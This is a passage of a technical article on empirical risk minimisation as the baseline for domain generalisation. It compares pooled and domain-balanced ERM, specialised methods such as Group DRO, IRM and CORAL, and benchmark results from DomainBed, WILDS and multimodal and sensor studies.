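# Empirical risk minimisation as the baseline for out-of-distribution generalisation, and how to evaluate it fairly

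## Training on pooled data and the methods proposed to improve on it

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model. It means searching for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. The principle comes from Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory and assumes that future examples follow the same distribution as past ones. Real data often violate that assumption. For example, a model that worked well may start to make mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner or a biologist moves a camera trap to another valley. Researchers call any difference between the training and test distributions a distribution shift, and the ability to predict well despite it out-of-distribution generalisation.

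Over the past fifteen years, researchers have published dozens of training methods meant to improve on ERM under distribution shift ("specialised methods" from here on). ERM has remained the reference point because few specialised methods reliably beat it in controlled comparisons. To interpret such a comparison, readers need to know exactly what ERM minimises, which is less settled than they might expect from the name.

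### Two ways to average over domains

A predictor $f$ maps an input $x$, such as an image, to a label, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the true label $y$. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss over the distribution $P$ that produces the data:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Nobody has access to $P$ itself, only to $n$ examples from it. ERM therefore minimises the average over those examples, the empirical risk:

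$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Now let the examples come from several domains, where a domain is a set of examples from one condition: one hospital, one camera, one drawing style. The domains used in training are the source domains. Say there are $D$ of them, with $n_d$ examples in domain $d$ and an average loss $\hat R_d(f)$ on those examples. Pooling everything and averaging gives

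$$\hat R_{\text{pool}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\ell(f(x_i^d),y_i^d)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{n_d}{n}\,\hat R_d(f),$$

so each domain counts in proportion to its size. The alternative is to average within each domain first and then across domains:

$$\hat R_{\text{bal}}(f)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\hat R_d(f).$$

Suppose a hospital group has 9,000 scans from one site and 1,000 from another. Pooling by example gives the sites weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging by domain gives them 0.5 each, so each scan from the small site counts nine times as much as one from the large site. The weighting can change which model training selects. For example, model A might make errors on 5% of scans at the large site and 25% at the small one, while model B makes errors on 10% at both. Pooled training then selects A, which has the lower pooled error (7% against 10%), while balanced training selects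 B, which has the lower domain-averaged error (10% against 15%).

Both versions are called ERM. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a paper on predicting adverse events in intensive care, writes ERM as the domain average and notes that this equals pooled training only when all domains have the same size. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "pooling-ERM", but its formula is the domain average. Strictly speaking, ERM is the pooled version, and the domain average would be better called domain-balanced ERM.

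Most of the evidence on ERM concerns the balanced version. It comes from DomainBed, a test suite introduced by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to compare methods on seven image datasets under one protocol. At every training step, DomainBed gives the algorithm one small batch from each source domain, all of the same size. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the real batch size is therefore the nominal one times the number of source domains. With DomainBed's default of 32 images, a model with three source domains trains on 96 images per step and a model with five trains on 160.

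So this baseline does use domain labels. Saenko, Plummer and colleagues express the usual view in their abstract on ERM++, a strengthened version of ERM. They say that specialised methods add complexity by using domain labels, while ERM simply minimises the risk on the source domains. This is true of the loss function, which ignores where an image came from, but DomainBed's sampler uses the labels to balance each batch. Someone with images of unknown origin therefore cannot run this baseline. And an author who trains a new method on balanced batches and ERM on shuffled ones has changed both the method and the sampling.

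### The task

Domain generalisation means learning from several labelled source domains to predict on a target domain without using any data from it in training. The usual protocol holds out each domain in turn. PACS, for instance, has four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Experimenters train a model on the first three and test it on sketches, then train a new model for each of the other targets. The published "accuracy on PACS" is the mean over the four models, which can conceal large differences between domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained a mean of 85.5% with ERM, with 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches.

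In the neighbouring task of domain adaptation, the learner also has unlabelled examples from the target domain during training, so it can measure how the target differs from the sources and correct for it. In domain generalisation, it has to rely on an assumption about what stays the same. A method that trains on target images, even unlabelled ones, is solving an easier problem, so its score should not be listed in the same table as domain generalisation results.

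The literature is less uniform about the goal. Zhu and colleagues treat the target as a random draw from a population of domains and minimise the expected error on it. They also let the predictor use a description of the target domain at test time, for instance the age of the person who labelled the texts, which is closer to the original formulation by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011 than to DomainBed, where the predictor receives the image and nothing else. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set a harsher target, the largest risk over all domains that could conceivably occur:

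$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^{e}(f).$$

A benchmark that averages results over held-out domains roughly estimates the expected error. A method designed to reduce worst-case error may succeed at that and still score poorly on such a benchmark.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change.

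In the first kind of shift, usually called covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. For example, a sketch of a giraffe looks very different from a photograph of one, but both are labelled "giraffe". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) judge in their preprint that six of DomainBed's seven datasets are of this type. A single predictor could in principle be right in every domain, but training on photographs is not guaranteed to find it.

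The relation between input and label can also change across domains. Zhu and colleagues call this posterior drift and take their main examples from language. For instance, one annotator may mark a sentence as offensive while another does not. If each annotator is a domain, no function of the sentence alone can match both labels.

In the third kind, the data consist of groups, and only their proportions change. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the training distribution as a mixture of groups $P_g$ and allow the test distribution to be any other mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The natural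 measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the worst-group accuracy.

Spurious correlations, links between a feature and the label that hold in training but can fail later, fall under more than one of these headings. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label and the background is only correlated with it. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the digit does not fully determine the label. Arjovsky and colleagues took the MNIST handwritten digits, gave 0 to 4 the label 0 and 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but switched the colour with a probability of 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Because the labels are noisy, colour carries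 information about the label that the digit's shape lacks, and the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test domain. Colored MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which $P(Y\mid X)$ changes between domains.

| Dataset | Task | Domains or groups | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 digits, 2 classes | three rates of agreement between colour and label | relation of label to input |
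| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 digits, 10 classes | six rotations, 0° to 75° | inputs |
| PACS | 9,991 images, 7 classes | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | inputs |
| VLCS | 10,729 photographs, 5 classes | four older photo collections | inputs |
| Office-Home | 15,588 images of objects, 65 classes | art, clip art, product pictures, real photographs | inputs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 camera-trap photographs, 10 classes | four camera locations | inputs |
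| DomainNet | 586,575 images, 345 classes | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | inputs |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 training images, 2 classes | four pairings of bird and background | proportions of subgroups |

Waterbirds is not part of DomainBed and is not domain generalisation in the strict sense, since all four groups appear in training.

### What the specialised methods minimise instead

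**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average over domains by the maximum:

$$\min_f\;\max_{d}\;\hat R_d(f).$$

The objective is to make the loss on the worst domain as low as possible. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group (here, each domain). At every update, it multiplies each weight by $\exp(\eta\cdot\text{loss})$, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. With two domains at losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and a step size $\eta$ of 1, equal weights become about 0.35 and 0.65 after one update. DomainBed's default step size is 0.01, so the weights change slowly there.

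Group DRO's focus on the group with the highest training loss has little effect when a network fits its training data perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in portraits of celebrities, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under default settings. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, Group DRO rose to 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

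They also tested a simpler remedy, drawing training examples from every group with equal probability. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% with ERM to 88.0%, against 91.4% for Group DRO, so balanced sampling alone achieved most of Group DRO's gain over ERM. DomainBed's baseline also uses balanced sampling, but it balances whole domains rather than pairings of label and background. Equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. It reached 64.8%, against 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO.

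**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) starts from a different idea. Split the predictor into a featuriser $\varphi$, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $w$ on top. Arjovsky and colleagues look for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every source domain:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\;\sum_{d}\hat R_d(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\hat R_d(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every } d.$$

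Their toy example shows how the constraint works. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One domain has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear predictor of $Y$ gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Because the best weights differ between domains, features that keep $X_2$ violate the constraint. With $X_1$ alone, the best weight is 1 in both domains, so the constraint holds.

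Using $X_1$ alone makes the predictor invariant, but it raises the mean squared error in the first domain from about 0.9 to 10. Dropping $X_2$ therefore helps only if the link between $Y$ and $X_2$ breaks in the target domain. Group DRO would not drop $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain risks, and in this example the stationary point of every such average has a large coefficient on $X_2$.

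Solving the constrained problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so in practice people use a penalised version known as IRMv1:

$$\min_{f}\;\sum_d\Big(\hat R_d(f)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\hat R_d(w\cdot f)\big\|^2\Big).$$

Here $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's output. If a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty is positive. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the source domains carries over to new domains if there are enough source domains and they differ sufficiently. They could not prove the same for nonlinear models, the case that matters in practice.

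**CORAL** (correlation alignment) tries to make the domains look alike to the classifier. Sun and Saenko proposed it in 2016 for domain adaptation. For domain generalisation the penalty compares the source domains with one another. If $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ are the mean and the covariance matrix of the features in domain $d$, the objective is, up to scaling constants,

$$\min_{w,\,\varphi}\;\frac1D\sum_d\hat R_d(w\circ\varphi)+\gamma\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\|\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\|^2+\|C_d-C_{d'}\|_F^2\Big).$$

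The model should predict well from features whose averages and correlations are the same in every source domain. This is plausible for drawing styles, since the texture of a pencil line is little help in telling whether the animal is a horse. But in the toy example, the true cause $X_1$ has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a penalty on differences between feature distributions discourages the model from using the one variable it ought to use. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection against the whole family of feature-matching methods. A milder version of the problem arises whenever the classes are unevenly spread over domains. If one camera records mostly coyotes and another mostly rabbits, the distributions of good features should differ between them.

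**Mixup** leaves the loss alone and changes the examples. It takes two training examples from different domains and blends both the images and the labels, with a random share $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde x=a\,x_i+(1-a)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y=a\,y_i+(1-a)\,y_j,$$

and then minimises the average loss on the blends. A photograph of a dog at 70% laid over a sketch of a horse at 30% gets the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 horse". The hope is that a model whose predictions change gradually between the source domains will also behave sensibly on images that resemble none of them exactly. At DomainBed's default setting most blends are close to one of the two originals.

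**Weight averaging** changes neither the loss nor the data. The experimenter trains as usual, saves the network's weights $\theta$ at regular intervals $c$ from step $m$ onwards, and uses the mean of the saved copies as the final model:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\theta_{m+ic}.$$

Averaging the weights of several good solutions tends to land in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and *SWAD* (2021) argues that flat solutions hold up better on new domains. SWAD is a denser variant of weight averaging that saves weights at every step rather than once every few epochs. Weight averaging is the only one of the five methods that doesn't use domain labels, and it can be combined freely with the other four, which makes it awkward to include in a comparison. *SelfReg* (2021), which proposes a specialised method, uses weight averaging in a side experiment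 but leaves it out of the DomainBed runs to keep the comparison fair.

All five methods contain ERM as a special case. IRMv1 and CORAL reduce to domain-balanced ERM when $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ is zero, and Group DRO does so when its step size is zero and the weights stay equal. Mixup returns the original examples if $a$ is always 0 or 1, and averaging over one saved copy of the model returns that copy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most of the methods they tested could match ERM. It also makes a tie with ERM hard to interpret, because the extra term may have been active without helping, or the hyperparameter search may have nearly turned it off.

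## What controlled comparisons have found since 2020

Until 2020, researchers who proposed a specialised method usually compared their results with numbers from older papers, even when those papers used different networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected the published results, which range from 69.2% to 87.8% on PACS. MLDG, a 2018 method that simulates transfer between source domains during training, was listed at 70.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran it on a modern network, it reached 84.9%, while ERM on the same network reached 85.5%. The network and implementation therefore accounted for about 15 of the 18 points between MLDG's old score and the best published one.

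### How DomainBed runs a comparison

DomainBed removes such differences by running every method in the same way. The ICLR 2021 version covers ERM and thirteen specialised methods (the 2020 preprint covers fewer methods and reports different numbers). On the five datasets of ordinary images, every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and trains with the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

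1. Split every domain at random into a part with 80% of the examples and a part with 20%. The large parts of the source domains serve for training and the small parts for choosing hyperparameters. The large part of the target domain gives the final score.
2. Draw 20 configurations at random. Each fixes the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, plus whatever settings the method adds.
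3. Train a model with each configuration, choose one by a fixed rule, and record its accuracy on the target domain.
4. Repeat all of this three times with new splits, new configurations and new initial weights.

The seven datasets have 31 target domains in total, so each method needs 31 × 20 × 3 = 1,860 models. Leave-one-source-out validation needs further models, trained with a second domain held out. The whole study required 58,000 models.

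Each repetition restarts the hyperparameter search from scratch, so the standard errors include variation from the search. Many earlier papers varied only the random seed of a configuration they had already chosen.

The equal budget of 20 trials covers ERM's hyperparameter space much more thoroughly than DANN's. ERM has four settings to tune, while DANN, which trains a second network to guess the source domain and rewards features that make this harder, has about ten more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that more than 20 trials do not improve their results significantly, but the larger search they report, with 100 trials, is for ERM on PACS only. Accuracy in that search was 85.2% under pooled source validation, against 85.5% with 20 trials. This suggests that 20 trials were enough for ERM under that rule, but it doesn't show whether they were enough for DANN.

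### Fourteen methods under one protocol

The table gives each method's average over the seven datasets, first with pooled source validation and then with leave-one-source-out validation.

| Method | What it does | Pooled source validation (%) | Leave-one-source-out validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | matches the means and covariances of features across domains | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| SagNet | randomises the style of images and keeps their content | 67.2 | 63.6 |
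| Mixup | blends pairs of examples from different domains | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| MLDG | rehearses transfer between source domains | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| ERM | minimises the average loss | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| MTL | gives the classifier a summary of the domain as a second input | 66.2 | 63.5 |
| DANN | hides the source domain from a second network | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| ARM | works like MTL, with a separate network to compute the summary | 66.1 | 62.2 |
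| RSC | drops the most active features so that the model learns to use others | 66.1 | 62.7 |
| VREx | penalises differences in loss between domains | 65.6 | 60.6 |
| CDANN | applies DANN within each class | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| IRM | looks for features on which one classifier is optimal everywhere | 65.4 | 62.0 |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to domains with a high loss | 64.8 | 62.7 |
| MMD | matches the whole distribution of features across domains | 63.3 | 60.7 |

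ERM ranks fifth of fourteen methods under pooled source validation and is not the best on any single dataset. ARM leads on the two MNIST datasets, CORAL on VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, and SagNet on PACS and Terra Incognita. Using the best method for each dataset, if it were known in advance, would give an average of 68.3%, 1.7 points more than ERM. But the best of thirteen noisy scores will usually exceed a fourteenth even when all the methods are equally good, so this gap is weak evidence of what a practitioner could gain.

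CORAL is the only method that matches or beats ERM on every dataset under this rule. It ties on the two MNIST datasets and leads by 0.6 to 2.2 points on the other five. Its largest lead is on Office-Home, where it scores 68.7% against 66.5%, mostly because of the art domain (65.3% against 61.3%). CORAL also leads on Office-Home under other selection rules, by 2.8 points with leave-one-source-out validation and 2.0 with oracle selection.

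Some methods trail ERM on average because of a few bad results. IRM is 1.2 points behind, but nearly all of that gap comes from DomainNet, where it scores 33.9% against ERM's 40.9%. MMD scores 23.4% on DomainNet with a standard error of 9.5 points, about what one failed repetition out of three would produce. A method that occasionally fails is still worse for a practitioner, but an average lowered by such failures is better evidence of fragile training than of a flaw in the idea behind the method.

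Methods can also tie because they all fail. On the third domain of Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses, all fourteen methods score between 9.8% and 10.5% under pooled source validation, while random guessing would score 50%. The averages on this dataset, 51.5% for ERM and 52.0% for IRM, therefore don't show that either method copes with the reversal.

### The three claims against the tables

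Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz draw three conclusions:

- A carefully implemented ERM beats the best published results on average.
- Under equal conditions, no competitor beats ERM by more than one point.
- The way of choosing hyperparameters affects the results, so a method that doesn't specify one is incomplete.

The third is clearly right, because ERM's average ranges from 63.2% to 68.7% depending on the selection rule. The other two need more care.

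"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares ERM with the best published result on each of four datasets, which comes from a different method each time. ERM is more accurate on Rotated MNIST (98.0% against 97.2%), VLCS (77.5% against 75.9%) and Office-Home (66.5% against 65.5%). It is less accurate on PACS, with 85.5% against 87.8% for RSC. Across the four datasets, ERM averages 81.9% and the best published results average 81.6%.

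A margin of 0.3 points is weak support for saying that ERM "outperforms" the other methods. The Rotated MNIST result also needs a caveat, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz changed the dataset. Earlier studies typically rotated the same 1,000 digits for every domain, which leaks test digits into training and leaves few examples to learn from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead divided all 70,000 digits among the domains. Without this dataset, the averages are 76.5% and 76.4%. A safer reading of the first claim is that plain ERM matched the best of ten years of published methods.

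When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC on PACS in DomainBed, it scored 85.2%, 2.6 points below its published result and 0.3 below ERM. Either the published result benefited from more favourable conditions, or DomainBed's version of RSC is weaker than the original. They allow for the second explanation, saying that their result does not refute earlier work and that stronger implementations of the competing methods may improve on ERM. They also say that ERM's strength comes partly from a larger backbone than some of the earlier papers used.

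They state the second claim for every selection rule, but their own table contradicts it for leave-one-source-out validation, where CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points (65.0% against 63.2%). CORAL's lead is 0.9 points with pooled source validation and 0.5 with oracle selection.

The exception is weak evidence for CORAL because much of its lead comes from two of the 31 target domains. At one camera location in Terra Incognita, ERM scored 34.4% and CORAL 52.4%, with standard errors of 5.6 and 7.2 points. In one Colored MNIST domain, ERM scored 50.1% and CORAL 59.5%, with a standard error of 8.2 points for CORAL. If the two methods had tied in those two domains, CORAL's overall lead would have been about 0.7 points.

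The one-point limit also depends on which datasets are averaged. CORAL and ERM have identical scores on the two MNIST datasets under pooled source validation, so including them shrinks any average difference found on the other datasets. Over the five datasets of ordinary images, CORAL averages 64.6% and ERM 63.3%, a lead of 1.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant in their t-test. They still advise practitioners to use either ERM, as the safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

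Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also acknowledge the limits of a negative result. Nobody can prove that a method "does not outperform ERM" in general, only that it does not for particular datasets, networks and search ranges, and they leave readers to judge whether theirs are relevant. They doubt that all seven datasets are. For example, they see little reason to expect a network that has only seen photographs to classify cartoons, when anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons. They suggest better tests, including medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities.

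### Field data, tables and molecules

WILDS is a benchmark built from distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its datasets include satellite photographs, product reviews and tissue slides from several hospitals. Koh and Sagawa, in *WILDS* (2021), report that standard training did substantially worse on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data in every dataset, and that the gap remained with existing methods for distribution shift.

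This result differs from DomainBed's. The persistent gap shows that none of the methods tested had solved the problem on realistic data. It doesn't show that ERM is as good as its rivals, because a method could beat ERM by several points and still leave most of the gap open.

The longer preprint, *Wilds* (2020), announces a public leaderboard for training algorithms and model architectures. Such a leaderboard helps identify strong systems, but it is a poor test of a training method because two entries can differ in architecture as well as method.

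The WILDS dataset iWildCam consists of camera-trap photographs of animals. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Iwildcam2020 Wilds*, a third-party list of published results, puts ERM at 71.6% accuracy, Group DRO at 72.7%, CORAL at 73.3%, and Fish, a method that aligns gradients across domains, at 63.2%. The top entry, COSMO at 74.5%, treats species recognition as link prediction on a knowledge graph, so it differs from ERM in much more than the training objective. The list has no error bars or information on how hyperparameters were chosen. CORAL's 1.7-point lead over ERM is therefore worth checking but not established, although it is close to its 1.5-point lead on Terra Incognita, DomainBed's own camera-trap dataset.

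Early benchmarks consisted mostly of images and text, although many consequential predictions, such as credit scores and diagnoses, are based on tabular data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) responded to this imbalance. Its literature review finds that distribution shift in tabular data had received little attention. The review's notable exception is the Shifts benchmark, but only two of its five tasks are tabular.

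*Wild-Tab* (2023) covers tabular regression, with mean absolute error as the measure. Its three datasets each contain between 546,543 and 4,367,323 examples. It found that methods based on an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the input the features can retain, were more sensitive to their hyperparameters than other methods. A sensitive method can lose to ERM because a small hyperparameter search missed its good settings. It may do better with a larger search, but anyone who uses the method then has to run that search too.

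For graphs, the GOOD benchmark separates shifts where only the inputs change from shifts where the relation between input and label changes. In one of its datasets, GOOD-HIV, the model predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV, and the domains differ in either the size of the molecules or their scaffold (core structure). GOOD's *Leaderboard* gives means over ten runs, with standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points. Under the size shift, DANN beats ERM by about three points, both when only the inputs change (62.4 against 59.2) and when the relation between input and label changes (65.2 against 61.9). Under the scaffold shift, DANN is slightly behind ERM in both cases, and CORAL leads ERM by 1.1 and 0.5 points.

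An average over all shifts would hide this pattern. We would expect such a pattern if each method suits a particular kind of change. But DANN's advantage on size stands out among results for several methods in four settings, and the largest difference among that many results could be due to luck alone. The result would be more convincing if DANN also won on a size shift in a different set of molecules.

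### Models that combine several signals

The strongest challenge to the DomainBed result comes from a study whose abstract seems to confirm it. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods for models that take in several kinds of signal at once, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers three tasks:

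- In action recognition, the model names what someone is doing. The domains are three different kitchens in the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, and humans, animals and cartoon characters in the HAC dataset.
- In fault diagnosis, the model detects faults in a motor from vibration and sound, and the domains are four operating conditions with different rotation speeds.
- In sentiment analysis, the model judges from video, audio and text whether a speaker is positive or negative. The domains are three datasets, one of them in another language.

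Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks. For each method and dataset, they tried the default configuration and ten random ones, and selected the one with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. They then trained that configuration with two more seeds and averaged the results. They conclude in the abstract that specialised methods "offer only marginal improvements" over ERM. The table below compares ERM with the best specialised method in each setting with several source domains. The last column shows a reference model trained on the target domain.

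| Data and signals | ERM (%) | Best specialised method (%) | Lead (points) | Trained on target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.78 | MBCD, 64.87 | 5.09 | 71.05 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and optical flow | 62.88 | MBCD, 67.20 | 4.32 | 75.58 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, audio and optical flow | 57.32 | MOOSA, 62.95 | 5.63 | 69.17 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, all three | 63.02 | SimMMDG, 68.09 | 5.07 | 74.54 |
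| HAC, video and audio | 68.93 | MOOSA, 70.95 | 2.02 | 92.81 |
| HAC, video and optical flow | 68.11 | MOOSA, 71.29 | 3.18 | 91.95 |
| HAC, audio and optical flow | 55.60 | MBCD, 58.79 | 3.19 | 80.26 |
| HAC, all three | 67.89 | CMRF, 71.41 | 3.52 | 91.67 |
| Fault diagnosis | 69.90 | MOOSA, 78.23 | 8.33 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment analysis | 65.63 | MOOSA, 66.60 | 0.97 | 75.22 |

"Marginal" is a fair word for the one-point gain on sentiment, but an odd one for the eight-point gain on fault diagnosis, which Dong and colleagues themselves describe in the text as a significant improvement over ERM. On EPIC-Kitchens with video and audio, the best method closes 45% of the gap between ERM and the model trained on the target kitchen. The corresponding figures are 28% for fault diagnosis and only 8% for HAC with video and audio.

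Comparing ERM with the best of eight methods gives that method a built-in advantage, as comparing it with the best of thirteen does in DomainBed. But here three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, beat ERM in all ten settings, so the leads don't depend on picking a new winner each time. MOOSA, which also trains the network to predict one signal from another and to solve jigsaw puzzles made from several signals, beats ERM by an average of 3.5 points. The ten settings are not independent, since four share the same kitchens and another four share the same HAC videos, but DomainBed has no comparable result.

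One reason for Dong and colleagues' caution is that the ranking changes with the task. MBCD, which trains the network using a running average of its own weights, ranks first twice on EPIC-Kitchens but last on fault diagnosis, at 69.14%, just below ERM. It also scores more than three points below ERM on sentiment. These results give little basis for choosing it for a fourth task.

Another reason is random variation. On HAC with video and audio, MOOSA scored 70.95% and ERM 68.93%, with standard deviations of 1.26 and 1.59 points over three seeds. The researchers regard the two-point lead as comparable to this noise. Their ranking by seed makes the lead look somewhat firmer, because MOOSA came second, second and first of nine, while ERM came sixth, fifth and seventh.

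The most serious objection to crediting these gains to the specialised methods alone is that a gain can nearly disappear when the network changes. The main experiments on action recognition use convolutional networks for video and audio. Dong and colleagues repeated the video and audio experiments with transformers, for ERM and four of the specialised methods. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best lead over ERM shrank from 5.09 points to 0.69, and MOOSA fell a point below ERM. On HAC, the best lead was 1.50 points, and MOOSA was again below ERM.

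Switching to the new network raised ERM's accuracy on HAC from 68.93% to 74.73%, a larger gain than any specialised method gave. On EPIC-Kitchens the switch made ERM worse, so transformers were not a general remedy either. The fault diagnosis experiment was not repeated with a different network, so its eight-point lead stands, but it rests on one dataset and a small four-layer network.

Dong and colleagues also tested large pretrained models without training them on the source domains. The largest version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 91.08% on HAC, about 20 points above the best specialised method and close to the model trained on the target. On EPIC-Kitchens, the best such model reached only 39.71%, far below ERM. They attribute the difference to the kind of shift, since training on web images prepares a model well for changes in visual style but not for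 close-up views of hands in a kitchen.

A large advantage over ERM can nearly disappear when the signals are noisy. When trained on motor data from a single operating condition, MBCD scored 63.33% on a second condition and ERM scored 45.08%. After Dong and colleagues added random noise to the signals, the scores fell to 17.16% and 16.83%.

### Movement data from smartphones

In a larger study from September 2026, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin varied the training objective separately from the rest of the pipeline. They ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking, sitting or climbing stairs from three-second recordings of a phone's motion sensors. In one set of tests, the target domain was a dataset from a different collection effort or a different position on the body. In the other, the people and the device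 stayed the same and only the position changed, for example from the thigh to the upper arm.

Changing only the position was a harder test than changing the dataset, although it sounds milder. Plain ERM averaged about 68% across datasets and 48% across positions.

Napoli and Borin compared ERM with twelve alternative objectives on four networks. They split the data so that nobody appeared in both training and validation. They drew each batch equally from all source domains, and chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by accuracy on those domains.

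Across datasets, no alternative was significantly better than ERM overall, and several were significantly worse. Across positions, no alternative differed significantly from ERM. The best alternative was ERM++, which led ERM by 0.8 points across datasets. ERM++ is a more careful version of ERM that still minimises the average loss, but warms up the classifier first, controls the fine-tuning and averages the weights.

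Results differed between networks in ways the overall averages don't show. In the tests across datasets, ERM++ gained 2.3 points on one of the four networks and 2.0 on another, while other methods lost points mainly on a third.

Napoli and Borin also compared every configuration they had tried, including those that validation would have rejected. In the tests across datasets, all twelve alternatives were worse than ERM on average, by between 0.8 and 7.0 points. VREx did worst, beating ERM in only 21% of runs. In the tests across positions, ten of the twelve beat ERM in more than half of their runs, and the average differences were small, from 1.0 point worse to 1.4 points better. Picking an unsuitable setting therefore hurt performance much more in the tests across datasets.

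Changes outside the objective improved accuracy more than changes to the objective did. Dynamic Domain Generalization (DDG), a module that adapts the network's filters to each input, raised accuracy across datasets by a significant 1.4 points while the objective remained ERM. The best form of self-supervised pretraining, in which the network first learns from the source recordings without their labels, raised accuracy across positions by a significant 1.9 points.

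Combining methods produced larger gains. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% across datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM. Across positions, ERM++ with DDG and pretraining reached 52.5%, a gain of 4.9 points. Both gains were significant, and both combinations still trained the network to minimise the average loss.

Testing one change at a time can miss such effects. On one convolutional network, ERM++, DDG and pretraining lowered accuracy across positions by 0.5, 0.2 and 2.0 points when applied separately, but raised it by 5.8 points when combined. A specialised method that only matches ERM on a standard network may therefore still help in another pipeline, but researchers have to find that pipeline without looking at the target domain.

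The gains of 2.9 and 4.9 points probably overestimate what a new user would get. Thirteen objectives, five ways of initialising the network and four architectural options give 260 combinations. Napoli and Borin chose the hyperparameters within each combination on source data, but they ranked the combinations by accuracy on the target domains, so the top score is partly due to luck. The evidence for DDG itself is stronger, because it appears in all ten of the best combinations across datasets and in nine of the ten best across positions.

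The largest improvement was on the model with the weakest baseline, a transformer for motion data, where ERM++ and DDG together raised accuracy across datasets from 63.0% to 72.5%. Plain ERM already reached 70.8% on a residual network, another of the four models in the study.

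## Why pooled training is hard to beat, and the shifts on which it fails

Theory explains part of ERM's record in these comparisons. When one labelling rule holds in every domain and the network is flexible enough to represent it, minimising the pooled error is the right approach, and knowing which domain an example came from does not help. But when a feature predicts the label well in the source domains and badly in the target domain, the network still learns to rely on that feature, and its accuracy on the target domain can fall far below chance.

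### One labelling rule for every domain

Suppose that only the inputs change between domains, so that $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The risk on the target domain is then

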